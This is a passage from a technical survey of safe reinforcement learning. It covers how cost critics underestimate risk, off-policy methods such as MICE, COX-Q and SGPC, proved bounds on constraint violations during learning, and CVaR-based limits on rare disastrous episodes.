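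Wu and colleagues measured the bias in the cost estimates of SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy method. They compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, the predictions were far too low and the policies often exceeded the cost limit. Gao and colleagues made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation in CPO and PID control. Both methods are on-policy, so old data are not the only cause of the bias.

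### Stored experience

An on-policy learner discards each batch after using it. As its policy becomes safer, new batches contain fewer accidents, and a critic trained on them may no longer estimate the cost of dangerous states accurately. The learner therefore has to keep having accidents to maintain those estimates, which is why Ray and colleagues favored methods with a memory.

An off-policy learner stores past steps in a replay buffer and samples from them at random. If the buffer holds a million steps and the learner draws 256 for every new one, each collision is used in about 256 updates on average before newer data overwrite it. The agent therefore needs fewer collisions to learn the same thing.

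Off-policy learning reduces the number of accidents needed for training but makes the underestimation of cost worse. The stored data come from earlier policies, so the critic has to predict costs for actions that those policies seldom took. Its errors are therefore larger, and the new policy is more likely to select actions whose costs the critic underestimates.

Wu and colleagues counter this with Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), which trains several critics that differ only in their starting weights and estimates the cost as their mean prediction plus k standard deviations. If four critics predict 18, 20, 22 and 24, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so with k = 2 the estimate is 25.5, just over a limit of 25. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains its four critics toward the larger of two randomly drawn predictions,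 which makes it less likely that an action is accepted as safe because of a single low prediction.

### MICE: a memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues tried taking the larger of two cost predictions on two navigation tasks and found that some underestimation remained, which they attribute to correlation between the two networks. Their own method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), raises the estimated cost near states where something unsafe has already happened.

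MICE stores the unsafe states that the previous iteration's policy visited, compressed by a random projection. For each new state it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an intrinsic cost,

c^I = √( Σ ξ/(l² + ξ) ),

where l is the distance to a stored state and ξ = 0.001. Before normalization, this is 3.2 if all ten are identical to the new state, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 at a distance of 1. The critic then learns from c + βc^I in place of c. This resembles the cost shaping in the original CPO experiments, with a memory in place of the trained failure predictor.

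The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured along sampled episodes, and falls when the estimate is above it. The formula also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update. With γ = 0.99, this factor is less than 0.01 after 500 updates. The convergence proof requires the added cost to disappear, so if the program follows the formula literally, the protection against underestimating the cost fades during training.

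MICE-CPO uses the increased cost in CPO's surrogate and cost gradient, and MICE-PIDLag uses it in the PID multiplier. The bound on the next policy's cost is CPO's Proposition 2 with the limit lowered by the new policy's expected intrinsic cost. Like Proposition 2, it assumes exact advantages, so it does not cover the estimation errors that MICE is meant to correct.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a robot must not run too fast, with six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. They report learning curves but no tables. MICE stayed within the limit throughout training on the speed tasks, and on the navigation tasks it had far fewer violations than the baselines at similar or better returns. The critic's bias also moved close to zero. But the memory contains only recent unsafe states, so the agent has to keep visiting some of them.

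### COX-Q: limiting cost during exploration

An off-policy learner can collect data with a policy that explores more than the one it is training. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced ORAC, a method that explores actions with a high optimistic estimate of reward and a low optimistic estimate of cost. ORAC does not enforce the cost limit while it collects data. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) added that control in a method called COX-Q.

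When the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q shifts the action in the direction that increases reward. When the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q starts from the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient and removes any part that would raise cost or lower reward. For example, with a reward gradient of (1, 1), a cost gradient of (1, 0) and λ = 0.5, the combined direction (0.5, 1) would still raise the cost, so COX-Q changes it to (0, 1). It also shortens any shift that would take the predicted cost over the limit. If the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10 and the cost rises by 4 per unit of movement, the shift can be at most 0.5. COX-Q adjusts the maximum shift using recently measured costs, which gives some protection when the critic is wrong.

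To counter underestimation, COX-Q uses five critics, each of which predicts a set of quantiles of the future cost instead of a single average. Other methods use such critics to limit risk. COX-Q pools the quantiles and discards the lowest ones. If the pooled values were 0, 2, 10, 12 and 16, discarding the 0 would raise the mean from 8 to 10.

The hardest test was simulated driving, with scenarios for overtaking on a highway and turning left at an intersection and at a T-junction. Training lasted 512,000 steps with one seed per method. The table totals the results of 2,000 test runs in each scenario and counts collisions and road departures as unsafe training events.

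| Method | Test collisions | Test timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID control | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC with COX-Q's critics | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

The on-policy method had about three times as many unsafe training events as COX-Q in the same number of steps, which supports using stored experience. CAL had the fewest, though its final policies collided more often. None of the methods came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01, which was deliberately set near zero. Even at the intersection, COX-Q's best scenario, 14 of 2,000 runs were unsafe. At a cost of 10 each, they bring the average cost to 0.07, seven times the limit.

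On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10 and ten seeds, COX-Q's final costs were below the limit and its returns matched or exceeded those of the off-policy baselines. Early in training, however, its critics underestimated cost and its policies exceeded the limit. In a separate test, changing the exploration rule made little difference on the navigation tasks. Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that underestimation of cost, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

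### SGPC: guidance toward nearby actions

In Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, the target is the oscillation that follows when a multiplier falls and the policy drifts back over the limit. While updating the policy, their method tries 15 or 63 small random changes to the chosen action and selects the change Δa that minimizes

0.1‖Δa‖₁ + max(0, Q^C(s, a + Δa) − ĝ − d),

where ‖Δa‖₁ is the total size of the change. No change is also an option. The update pulls the policy toward the selected action, with a multiplier that rises whenever the method finds an improvement and never falls. The agent's actions in the environment still come directly from the policy.

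The term ĝ is the critic's average prediction minus the average discounted cost of recent episodes. If these averages are 6 and 9, ĝ is −3 and every prediction rises by 3. This corrects a uniform error but not one that varies between states. The two averages also cover different states, and Liu and colleagues call the correction a heuristic. Choosing the lowest of many predictions could in principle reintroduce selection bias, though the errors are probably similar for such similar actions.

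The experiments added SGPC to two off-policy methods, SAC and TD3, and covered eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Training took 1 million steps on Ant and 3 million on the other tasks below. Each entry gives the final return, with the cost in parentheses.

| Method | Ant | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,331 (22.1) | 20.6 (21.3) | 34.8 (25.9) | 32.6 (26.9) |
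| SAC with PID control | 1,618 (27.9) | 26.2 (26.5) | 34.8 (23.1) | 33.2 (22.0) |
| SAC-SGPC | 2,886 (7.0) | 25.6 (12.6) | 31.8 (13.0) | 29.4 (14.4) |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 2,540 (20.0) | 23.5 (24.1) | 29.9 (27.3) | 34.7 (16.5) |
| TD3-SGPC | 2,201 (5.0) | 23.3 (9.6) | 29.5 (14.4) | 33.8 (8.8) |
| CPO | 2,369 (35.2) | 7.1 (19.4) | 12.1 (29.6) | 12.0 (31.1) |

Across all eight tasks, neither version of SGPC had an average final cost above 15.6. CPO's low returns on the navigation tasks are partly due to the short training, since its return on PointGoal exceeded 20 in the 10-million-step comparisons. Without the guidance, SAC's cost on PointGoal rose from 12.6 to 22.4. Liu and colleagues did not test SGPC without ĝ or report the critic's bias, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting the estimated cost.

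### The price of pessimism

If a learner overestimates every policy's cost by m, it stops at a true cost of d − m. For small m, the lost reward is about m times the optimal multiplier. A courier who overestimates cost by 0.5 takes the fast route one day in six instead of one in three and earns 6.67 instead of 7.33. If the overestimate is greater than 1, even the slow route appears infeasible.

SGPC's caution reduced its return on some tasks. On CarGoal, SAC-SGPC incurred about half the allowed cost, and its return was 9% lower than that of SAC with PID control, which also met the limit. On PointButton the loss was 11%. On Ant, SAC-SGPC had the highest return of any method in the table, at a cost of only 7.0. The older multiplier methods may have lost more reward there to unstable training than SGPC lost to caution.

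*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses an upper estimate of cost like CAL's to learn from a fixed dataset, and acknowledges that this estimate narrows the set of permitted policies. CAL's quadratic penalty is meant to recover the lost reward by steadying the policy near the cost limit. As data accumulate there, the critics should agree more closely and the overestimate should shrink, but this may not happen quickly enough when costs are rare. Li, Kooij and Spaan ran CAL with one update per step instead of its usual 20, because the higher rate soon made it too cautious. In their overtaking scenario, ORAC failed to reach the goal in time in 887 of 2,000 runs.

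### What a margin on the limit can fix

Instead of using these methods, a designer could train with a lower limit, d − m. This works for errors that are roughly the same for every policy, such as a critic that is always 3 too low or a surrogate that repeatedly misses 2 units of cost. It also helps with sampling noise. With a standard error of 4.6, a policy whose true cost is 25 has only a 5% chance of passing a limit of 17.4. Selecting from several policies weakens this protection, because the chance that at least one of five such policies passes is 23%.

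Setting a lower cost limit as a safety margin cannot help when a batch contains no accidents, because the measured cost is then zero, which satisfies any limit the designer could set. It also cannot help when the critic predicts the same cost for a safe and an unsafe action, because the lower limit then only raises the Lagrange multiplier.

A constant margin also largely fails to correct errors that vary between states. Gao and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing MICE's intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, which acts much like a margin. Returns fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. That difference may be noise, but a constant leaves the ranking of actions almost unchanged. MICE's intrinsic cost does change the ranking, because it raises the estimated cost of actions that lead back to known hazards relative to other actions.

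## Proved limits on violations during learning, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, theorists have proved limits on total violations over a training run that allow for estimation errors, mostly for problems small enough to list every state in a table. CPO's bound covers only how far the cost can exceed its limit after a single update, and it assumes exact estimates. A safety margin or a better critic can reduce violations but doesn't bound their total.

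### Regret and two sums of violation

These results concern a learner that runs K episodes in an unknown environment, using policy πₖ in episode k. If π* is the best feasible policy, the learner's regret is the reward it misses by not using π* from the start,

Σₖ (J(π*) − J(πₖ)).

There are two ways to add up violations. The signed sum is

Σₖ (J^C(πₖ) − d),

in which an episode below the limit cancels an equal excess in another. The positive sum,

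Σₖ max(0, J^C(πₖ) − d),

counts only the excesses, like the cost regret in the C-TRPO experiments. Papers call the signed sum "soft" or "weak" violation and the positive sum "hard" or "strong" violation.

Suppose the limit is 2 and the policies used in ten episodes alternate between expected costs of 0 and 4. The signed sum is 5 × (−2) + 5 × 2 = 0, and the positive sum is 5 × 2 = 10. After a thousand episodes, the signed sum is still 0, while the positive sum is 1,000. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, use the same kind of alternating sequence to argue that an algorithm with zero signed violation can still use an unsafe policy in half of all episodes.

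Positive and negative regret can cancel too, because an infeasible policy may earn more than π*. For the courier whose multiplier cycles through three values, the regret and the signed violation each sum to zero over a cycle, but the positive violation grows by 2 every cycle.

A useful bound must grow more slowly than the number of episodes K, so that the average violation per episode tends to zero. If the positive sum is at most V, the policy's expected cost can exceed the limit by x or more in at most V/x episodes. For a million episodes and a bound of √K = 1,000, it can exceed the limit by 0.5 or more in at most 2,000 episodes. A bound on the signed sum does not cap this number, because episodes below the limit can offset those above it.

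### Optimistic planning

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, proved bounds of order √K on both regret and positive violation. Their method, OptCMDP, counts what happens after each action in each state and puts a confidence interval around every transition probability and cost. It then searches all environments that fit these intervals for the policy and environment that together give the highest expected reward within the cost limit.

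The true environment is very probably among the candidates, so π* is always a permitted choice, and the promised reward is at least J(π*). Any shortfall in the real reward must come from estimation error. The same holds for the cost. Writing Ĵ^C for the estimated cost, we have

max(0, J^C − d) ≤ max(0, J^C − Ĵ^C) + max(0, Ĵ^C − d).

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses this split to turn a proof about signed violation into one about positive violation. For OptCMDP, the last term is zero because the planner keeps the estimated cost within the limit. That leaves only the estimation error, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. If the error is 1/√k in episode k, the total over K episodes is about 2√K, or 200 after 10,000 episodes.

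This learner estimates cost optimistically, using the lowest value that fits the data, so it tries actions that may be dangerous until the data rule them out. It also solves a large linear program before every episode. With 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, the program has on the order of 10,000 unknowns. A variant with on the order of 500 has the same leading term in its bounds.

Efroni and colleagues also analyzed two methods with a learned multiplier, which need less computation and are closer to the methods used with neural networks. They could bound only the signed sums for these methods. With a multiplier method, the estimated cost can exceed the limit in some episodes, so the last term in the inequality may not be zero. They believed the weaker result came from the optimization method itself, but left open whether a better proof was possible.

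### Triple-Q

Both methods with multipliers still estimated the transition probabilities. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, presented the first model-free method with sublinear regret and zero violation that does not need a simulator. They call it Triple-Q because it combines three quantities: an action value Q for reward, an action value Q^C for cost, and a "virtual queue" Z. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest

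Q(s,a) − (Z/η) Q^C(s,a), with η = K^0.2.

Z/η is thus the multiplier. Z stays fixed for a block of K^0.6 episodes so that the action values have time to adapt, and then changes to

Z ← max(0, Z + average estimated cost in the block − (d − ε)).

With 100,000 episodes, the method uses 100 blocks of 1,000. At the start of each block, it also resets its learning rates, because the action values must now fit a new multiplier.

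The number ε tightens the limit. If estimation errors are ignored, summing the updates as for an ordinary multiplier bounds the signed violation by K^0.6 times the final Z, minus Kε. Wei and colleagues choose ε proportional to K^(−0.2), up to logarithms, so Kε grows as K^0.8. For large enough K, Kε exceeds the other terms combined, and the signed violation is zero or negative.

Tightening the limit reduces reward. Suppose a policy has expected cost d − σ, where σ is its slack. Using it in a fraction ε/σ of episodes and the best policy π* in the rest gives an expected cost of at most d − ε. For the courier, σ is 1, so with ε = 0.1 the mixture takes the slow route on a tenth of the days and follows π* on the others. Its expected cost is 1.9 and its reward is 7.2, a loss of 0.13 a day. Over K episodes the loss is proportional to Kε/σ, which is why Triple-Q's regret grows as K^0.8/σ.

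The claim of zero violation has two large qualifications. It refers to the signed sum, so the alternating policies with costs of 0 and 4 would also count as zero violation. It also requires a very large K. If we rescale the courier's costs to run from 0 to 1, the theorem applies only after more than 10^40 deliveries, although this problem has one state and two actions. Wei and colleagues also tried a version with neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

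### How slack enters the bounds

The proofs for multiplier methods use Slater's condition, that some policy is strictly within the limit, in two ways. A tightened limit is useful only if some policy can still satisfy it, so the slack σ restricts ε. The slack also bounds the ideal multiplier λ*. Because the duality gap is zero, J(π*) equals the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ*, which is at least the value for the policy π̄ with slack σ:

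J(π*) ≥ J(π̄) + λ*σ, so λ* ≤ (J(π*) − J(π̄))/σ.

For the courier, the right side is (7.33 − 6)/1 ≈ 1.33, which equals the optimal multiplier. A learner given such a bound can use it to cap λ.

The dependence on slack is partly unavoidable. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) constructs two problems, each with one state and one constraint. Any learner whose violation grows more slowly than √K in one problem must, with substantial probability, have regret of order √K/σ in the other. Halving the slack σ therefore doubles this lower bound on regret.

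Slater's condition requires only that a strictly feasible policy exist. The learner does not have to be given one, and neither Triple-Q nor the multiplier methods of Efroni and colleagues start from one.

### Removing the cancellation

Ghosh and colleagues obtained √K bounds on regret and positive violation without a model by changing when the learner updates the multiplier λ. Before each episode, the learner starts at λ = 0 and raises λ in small steps, recalculating the policy each time. It stops when the estimated cost meets the limit or λ reaches √K, whichever comes first, and then runs the policy. Capping λ at √K replaces the bound on λ that Slater's condition would provide, so the proof does not need that condition.

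An ordinary optimizer would not find the courier's best mixture of routes at any λ. Ghosh and colleagues therefore use a softmax policy, which gives better actions higher probabilities but keeps every action's probability above zero. If the courier's probability of going fast is 1/(1 + exp(−10(4 − 3λ))), it falls smoothly as λ rises and reaches 1/3 at λ ≈ 1.36.

The proof applies to linear CMDPs, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features. The bounds grow as d_f^1.5, where d_f is the number of features, and don't depend on the number of states. But the search is impractical because the required increment in λ shrinks as K^(−1.5H), where K is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. With 1,000 episodes of 5 steps, raising λ by 1 takes more than 10^22 increments.

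Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, answered the open question of Efroni and colleagues with a method that is efficient to run. They add two terms to the Lagrangian,

J(π) − λ(J^C(π) − d) + τ(entropy of π + λ²/2),

where entropy measures how random the policy is and τ sets the strength of both terms. The entropy term discourages extreme policies. The other term changes the multiplier's update to

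λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J^C − d),

kept between zero and a cap, so λ loses a little of its value at every step. Both terms act as friction, much as the proportional term does in PID control, and the policy spirals in toward a single point.

At that resting point, λ = (J^C − d)/τ, so the cost exceeds the limit by τλ. With τ = 0.1, the courier settles at p ≈ 0.378 and an expected cost of 2.13. With τ = 0.01, the cost is 2.01, but the damping is weaker. The proof chooses τ according to K to balance these effects, and it bounds both the regret and the positive violation by K^0.93, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weak. Ignoring those factors, it allows a total excess of about 380,000 over a million episodes, so up to 760,000 policies could exceed the limit by 0.5 or more.

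In simulations, the method did much better than its bound. Müller and colleagues used random problems with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, in which they made the reward and the constraint conflict. The ordinary multiplier method kept violating the limit throughout each run. A larger step size made its oscillations faster but no smaller, while the added terms damped them. The ordinary method looked better when measured by the signed sums. They found the settings for the simulations by trial, because the theorem's settings would have needed too many episodes to show a benefit.

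### Guarantees for the latest policy

Many earlier proofs, including the one for CRPO's convergence rate, apply to an average over the run or to a policy drawn at random from those tried. Designers usually want to deploy the final policy. Last-iterate convergence means that the reward of the latest policy πₖ approaches the best feasible reward and its violation tends to zero. The method of Müller and colleagues has this property.

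Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add a safety margin that shrinks over time. Their method, FlexDOME, requires the cost to stay below d − εₖ, with εₖ proportional to k^(−1/6) up to a logarithm. For the courier with τ = 0.1, a margin of 0.14 would be enough to cancel the excess that the friction causes. The violation in episode k is at most

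max(0, learning errors + bias from τ − εₖ).

The learning errors and the bias shrink at least as fast as the margin, up to logarithms, so a large enough margin eventually offsets them in every episode. The positive violation then stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs about signed sums only needed the total margin to offset the total error, which would not be enough here. The margins add up to a regret of order K^(5/6).

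| Method | Learns a model | Regret | Violation | Episodes needed to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Yes | √K | √K, positive | 4 times as many |
| Triple-Q | No | K^0.8 | 0, signed, for very large K | 32 times |
| Ghosh and colleagues | No | √K | √K, positive | 4 times |
| Müller and colleagues | Yes | K^0.93 | K^0.93, positive | about 16,000 times |
| FlexDOME | Yes | K^(5/6) | near-constant, positive | 64 times |

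A near-constant bound can still be large. Early in training, the margin may be larger than the slack, and then no policy satisfies the tightened limit. Zuo and colleagues assume the worst possible violation in every episode of this phase. The length of the phase grows at least as H⁹, where H is the number of steps in an episode, and also depends on the number of states and actions. For episodes of 5 steps, H⁹ is about two million. In their experiments, with 20 states, they multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the proved value was too cautious. FlexDOME still kept violations near zero, and when the limit was fixed it had slightly more regret than the best earlier method. Another theorem gives settings under which the latest policy has exactly zero violation and a reward within order ε of the best, after a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε⁴ up to a logarithm.

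FlexDOME needs a table of states and a learned model. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same friction terms but removes both requirements by estimating values with regression on features. For problems with a table of states, its bound on the episodes needed to bring the latest policy's shortfall and violation below ε grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε¹⁴ in the analysis by Müller and colleagues. Most of the improvement comes from a proof that keeps the cap on λ fixed as ε shrinks.

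Their assumptions are Slater's condition, features that represent the environment well, and a policy class that can closely follow each ideal update. If the policy class cannot do this, an error remains however long training lasts. For example, with 5-step episodes and a slack of 1, a policy-fitting error of 0.001 adds a term of about 1.5 to the bound, ignoring constants, while the total cost can be at most 5.

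*Towards Achieving Optimal Strong Regret and Constraint Violation* (ICML 2026) gives a model-free method for large state spaces with regret and positive violation close to the best possible. It suits designers who do not need a guarantee on the latest policy. The paper describes the method as computationally efficient, whereas the search by Ghosh and colleagues was not.

### Safety from the first episode

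All these bounds allow some violations, which are unavoidable without prior knowledge. Suppose a learner has two buttons, one with a cost of 4 and one with no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 1. The learner doesn't know which button is which. Its first policy must press at least one of them with a probability of 1/2 or more, and if that is the dangerous one, the expected cost is at least 2. No first policy is therefore feasible in both cases. Slater's condition holds in both, since always pressing the harmless button has no cost, so the existence of a safe policy is not enough to prevent violations. Müller and colleagues make the same general point that, without further information, a learner cannot know an action is unsafe until it tries it.

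A learner that knows a strictly feasible policy in advance can explore from the first day without exceeding the limit. Suppose the courier knows that the slow route has an expected cost of 1 and that no route can cost more than 10. Taking the fast route with probability 1/9 then has an expected cost of at most 8/9 + 10/9 = 2, which is within the limit. If later deliveries prove that the fast route costs at most 7, the probability can rise to 1/6, and it approaches 1/3 as the upper estimate approaches the true value of 4. The courier uses the highest plausible cost, whereas OptCMDP uses the lowest. The slack matters again, because a courier whose known route cost exactly 2 could not safely try anything riskier.

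*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) extends this idea to robots with continuous states and actions. With high probability, every policy their method runs satisfies J^C(πₖ) ≤ d. The method is model-based and starts with an approximate model of the dynamics, a known bound B on the model's error, and at least one policy whose J^C is below d by a fixed amount under all dynamics the bound allows. A simulator or previously collected data could supply the model.

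Before each episode, the method checks a candidate policy against many versions of the dynamics, sampled from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). The policy must meet a slightly stricter limit in all of them. If at least one sample is close enough to the real dynamics, the policy also meets the original limit in reality. A second constraint makes the agent visit uncertain states when the highest-reward policy would not collect enough information.

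To have a sufficiently close sample with probability 1 − q, the theory asks for

M ≥ log q / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

samples, where n is the number of state variables and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. For nine state variables, B = 1, φ = 2 and q = 0.01, M is about 27 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. They also tested a version with an ensemble of neural networks in Safety Gym and trained on a real robot, but the proof covers only the Gaussian-process version.

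Liu, Li and Yang (2026) distinguish relaxed feasibility, which allows small violations, from strict feasibility, which allows none. A designer who can accept some violations early in training can use a model-free method with a bound on the positive sum, but one who can accept none needs a safe policy to start from, whether or not the learner builds a model.

### From tables and features to neural networks

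The linear results assume that someone supplies the right features, whereas a neural network has to learn them. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study learned features, but only when the method chooses from a finite list of candidate feature maps that includes the true one. Learning features requires extra random actions, which can themselves be unsafe. The positive violation is of order √K for the policies the method returns, but of order K^(7/8) for the policies with random actions mixed in. They state that their bounds do not imply safety in each episode. They also tested an approximate neural version, which has no guarantee, on a Safety Gym task.

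Tran and colleagues go further by allowing the critic to come from a general class of functions, provided the class can represent the exact result of each backward step of value estimation. They leave continuous actions and neural actor-critic methods to future work, although most of the robots in the benchmark experiments use both.

Even if the assumptions held, the bounds would be of little use for these benchmarks. With stored data and a policy class that follows every update exactly, Tran and colleagues' bound grows as H¹⁶/(σε)⁶. In Safety Gym, H is 1,000 steps and the slack σ is at most the cost limit of 25. Setting ε to one unsafe step per episode gives about 4 × 10^39 episodes, before counting features or hidden constants, while typical experiments run for about 10,000. Friction and a shrinking margin are easy to add to a neural method, and the small simulations suggest that they help.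 But the designer would have to choose their settings through trial runs, as Müller and colleagues did in their experiments, and measure the violations that remain.

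## Average cost and rare disasters, 2015 to 2026

Even a learner that knew every policy's expected cost exactly could choose a policy with disastrous episodes. Suppose the limit is 25, as in Safety Gym. A steady policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while a risky policy has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 500 in the other 5%. Both have an expected cost J^C of 25 and meet the limit, so a method that uses only J^C does not favor the steady one. *SteinGate* also objects that a policy can meet a limit on expected cost by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs.

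The expected cost J^C also averages over starting states. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a deterministic simulation where only the starting position varied. Agents trained with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes.

A limit d on expected cost restricts disasters to some extent. If costs are never negative, the chance that an episode costs x or more is at most d/x, by Markov's inequality. With d = 25, at most 5% of episodes can cost 500 or more. The risky policy has as many such episodes as the limit allows.

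### Value at risk and the average of the worst episodes

Let C be the total cost of one episode and ε a small share of episodes, such as 5%. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest number that C exceeds in at most a share ε of episodes. Requiring VaR ≤ d is therefore the same as requiring that C exceed d with probability at most ε, which engineers call a chance constraint.

At ε = 5%, the risky policy looks safer than the steady one. Its VaR is 0, because exactly 5% of its episodes have any cost, while the steady policy's VaR is 25. At ε = 4%, the risky policy's VaR is 500. VaR does not depend on how far costs exceed it.

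The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. At ε = 5%, it is 25 for the steady policy and 500 for the risky one, so only the steady policy meets a CVaR limit of 25. CVaR is never lower than VaR or the expected cost, so any limit on CVaR also applies to them. If costs are never negative, CVaR is at most J^C/ε. A designer could therefore guarantee a 5% CVaR of at most 25 by limiting expected cost to 1.25, but this would rule out the steady policy too.

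Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this tail for standard methods. They trained each agent for a million steps, ran the final policy for 100 episodes, and averaged the ten highest costs. The table gives their results on PointGoal, with a limit of 25 and three or four training runs per method.

| Method | Return | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% |
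|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its average cost within the limit, but its worst episodes still cost more than five times the limit. The worst tenth of its episodes accounted for almost three quarters of its total cost. The other four methods exceeded the limit on average as well as in their worst episodes, so they provide little evidence that expected cost is a weak measure.

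### A multiplier for CVaR

To limit CVaR, a learner needs a way to estimate it and to calculate how it changes with the policy. Chow and colleagues use a formula from finance:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + (1/ε) E[max(0, C − ν)] }.

The minimum occurs when ν equals the VaR. For the steady policy at ε = 5%, ν = 0 gives 500 and ν = 25 gives the correct value of 25. For the risky policy, every ν between 0 and 500 gives 500.

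Their learner adjusts ν faster than it adjusts the policy, raising ν when more than a share ε of the sampled episodes cost more than ν and lowering it when fewer do. The policy follows the gradient of its main objective plus a penalty computed only from episodes that cost more than ν. The learner updates the multiplier λ as other slow-multiplier methods do, but uses the estimated CVaR in place of the expected cost.

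Under a limit on CVaR, the best policy may depend on the cost so far in the episode as well as the current state, because another unit of cost matters more in an episode that is already among the worst. Chow and colleagues therefore add a running total of the cost to the state in their actor-critic versions.

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a buyer who must decide when to purchase goods while the price doubles or halves at random. The aim was to minimize the average cost while keeping the average of the worst 5% of costs at or below 3. Without the constraint, their policy-gradient method had an average cost of 1.18 and a worst-5% average of 4.46. With the constraint, both figures were 2.00. This average cost was higher than necessary to meet the limit, which they attribute to a local optimum. An actor-critic version met the limit at a lower average cost of 1.34, with a worst-5% average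 of 2.21.

Another version limited the probability of a cost of 3 or more. Its VaR was 2.30, within the limit, but the worst 5% of its episodes had an average cost of 4.01. The policy-gradient experiments used 500,000 simulated episodes for each update, compared with 30 for Point and Car in the original Safety Gym experiments.

### CVaR in a trust region

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, reduce the need for data by assuming that episode costs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. CVaR then depends only on the mean and the standard deviation σ. At ε = 5% it is

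J^C + 2.06σ.

TRC trains one critic for the expected cost and another for the expected squared cost, and computes σ from the two. It builds surrogates for both, as CPO does for expected cost, and uses them to estimate CVaR. It then chooses a policy step within a trust region that keeps this estimate under a limit. If no step in the region meets the limit, it takes a recovery step like CPO's.

When the assumption is wrong, the formula can greatly underestimate CVaR. The risky policy has a standard deviation of 109, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 250, half the true value. The policy would therefore satisfy a CVaR limit of 300, even though its worst 5% of episodes each have a cost of 500.

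Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym's goal task, with a limit of 0.025 on the CVaR of cost per step at ε = 12.5%. With the Point robot, TRC entered hazards at an average rate of 0.003 per step, with a CVaR of 0.017. CPO's figures were 0.020 and 0.058, so its average was below 0.025 but its CVaR was well above the limit. TRC also scored higher, 12.9 against 8.3, when reward was divided by one plus the number of violations. But Kim and Oh calculated these CVaR figures with the same bell-curve formula, so the results are not a test of the bell-curve assumption.

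They then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real wheeled robot, a Jackal. CPO hit an obstacle in four of ten episodes and TRC in none. With only ten episodes, TRC's true collision rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. CPO's average violation rate on the robot was 0.276, far above the limit. Its collisions therefore show that it failed to keep even the average cost low after the move from simulation, not that a policy can be dangerous while its average cost is within the limit.

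### A bound that holds for any distribution

Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of a high cost using only the mean and standard deviation, whatever the shape of the distribution. For any t > 0,

P(C ≥ J^C + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Setting the right side to ε and solving for t gives a sufficient condition for the chance constraint:

J^C + √(1/ε − 1) σ ≤ d.

At ε = 5% the factor is √19 ≈ 4.36. For the risky policy the left side is 25 + 4.36 × 109 = 500, exactly its CVaR. Because the risky policy's CVaR equals the bound, no bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation can be tighter. For the steady policy, σ is zero and the left side is 25.

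Tangri and Calliess build this condition into CPO and call the method Canary. Canary has to estimate the expected square of the episode cost, which is not a sum of separate step costs, so they add the running total of the cost, y, to the state. Without discounting, a step with cost c raises the square of the total by c² + 2yc. If the cost so far is 3 and the next step costs 1, the square rises by 7, from 9 to 16. These increases add up to the squared episode cost, so CPO's usual surrogate can estimate its expectation.

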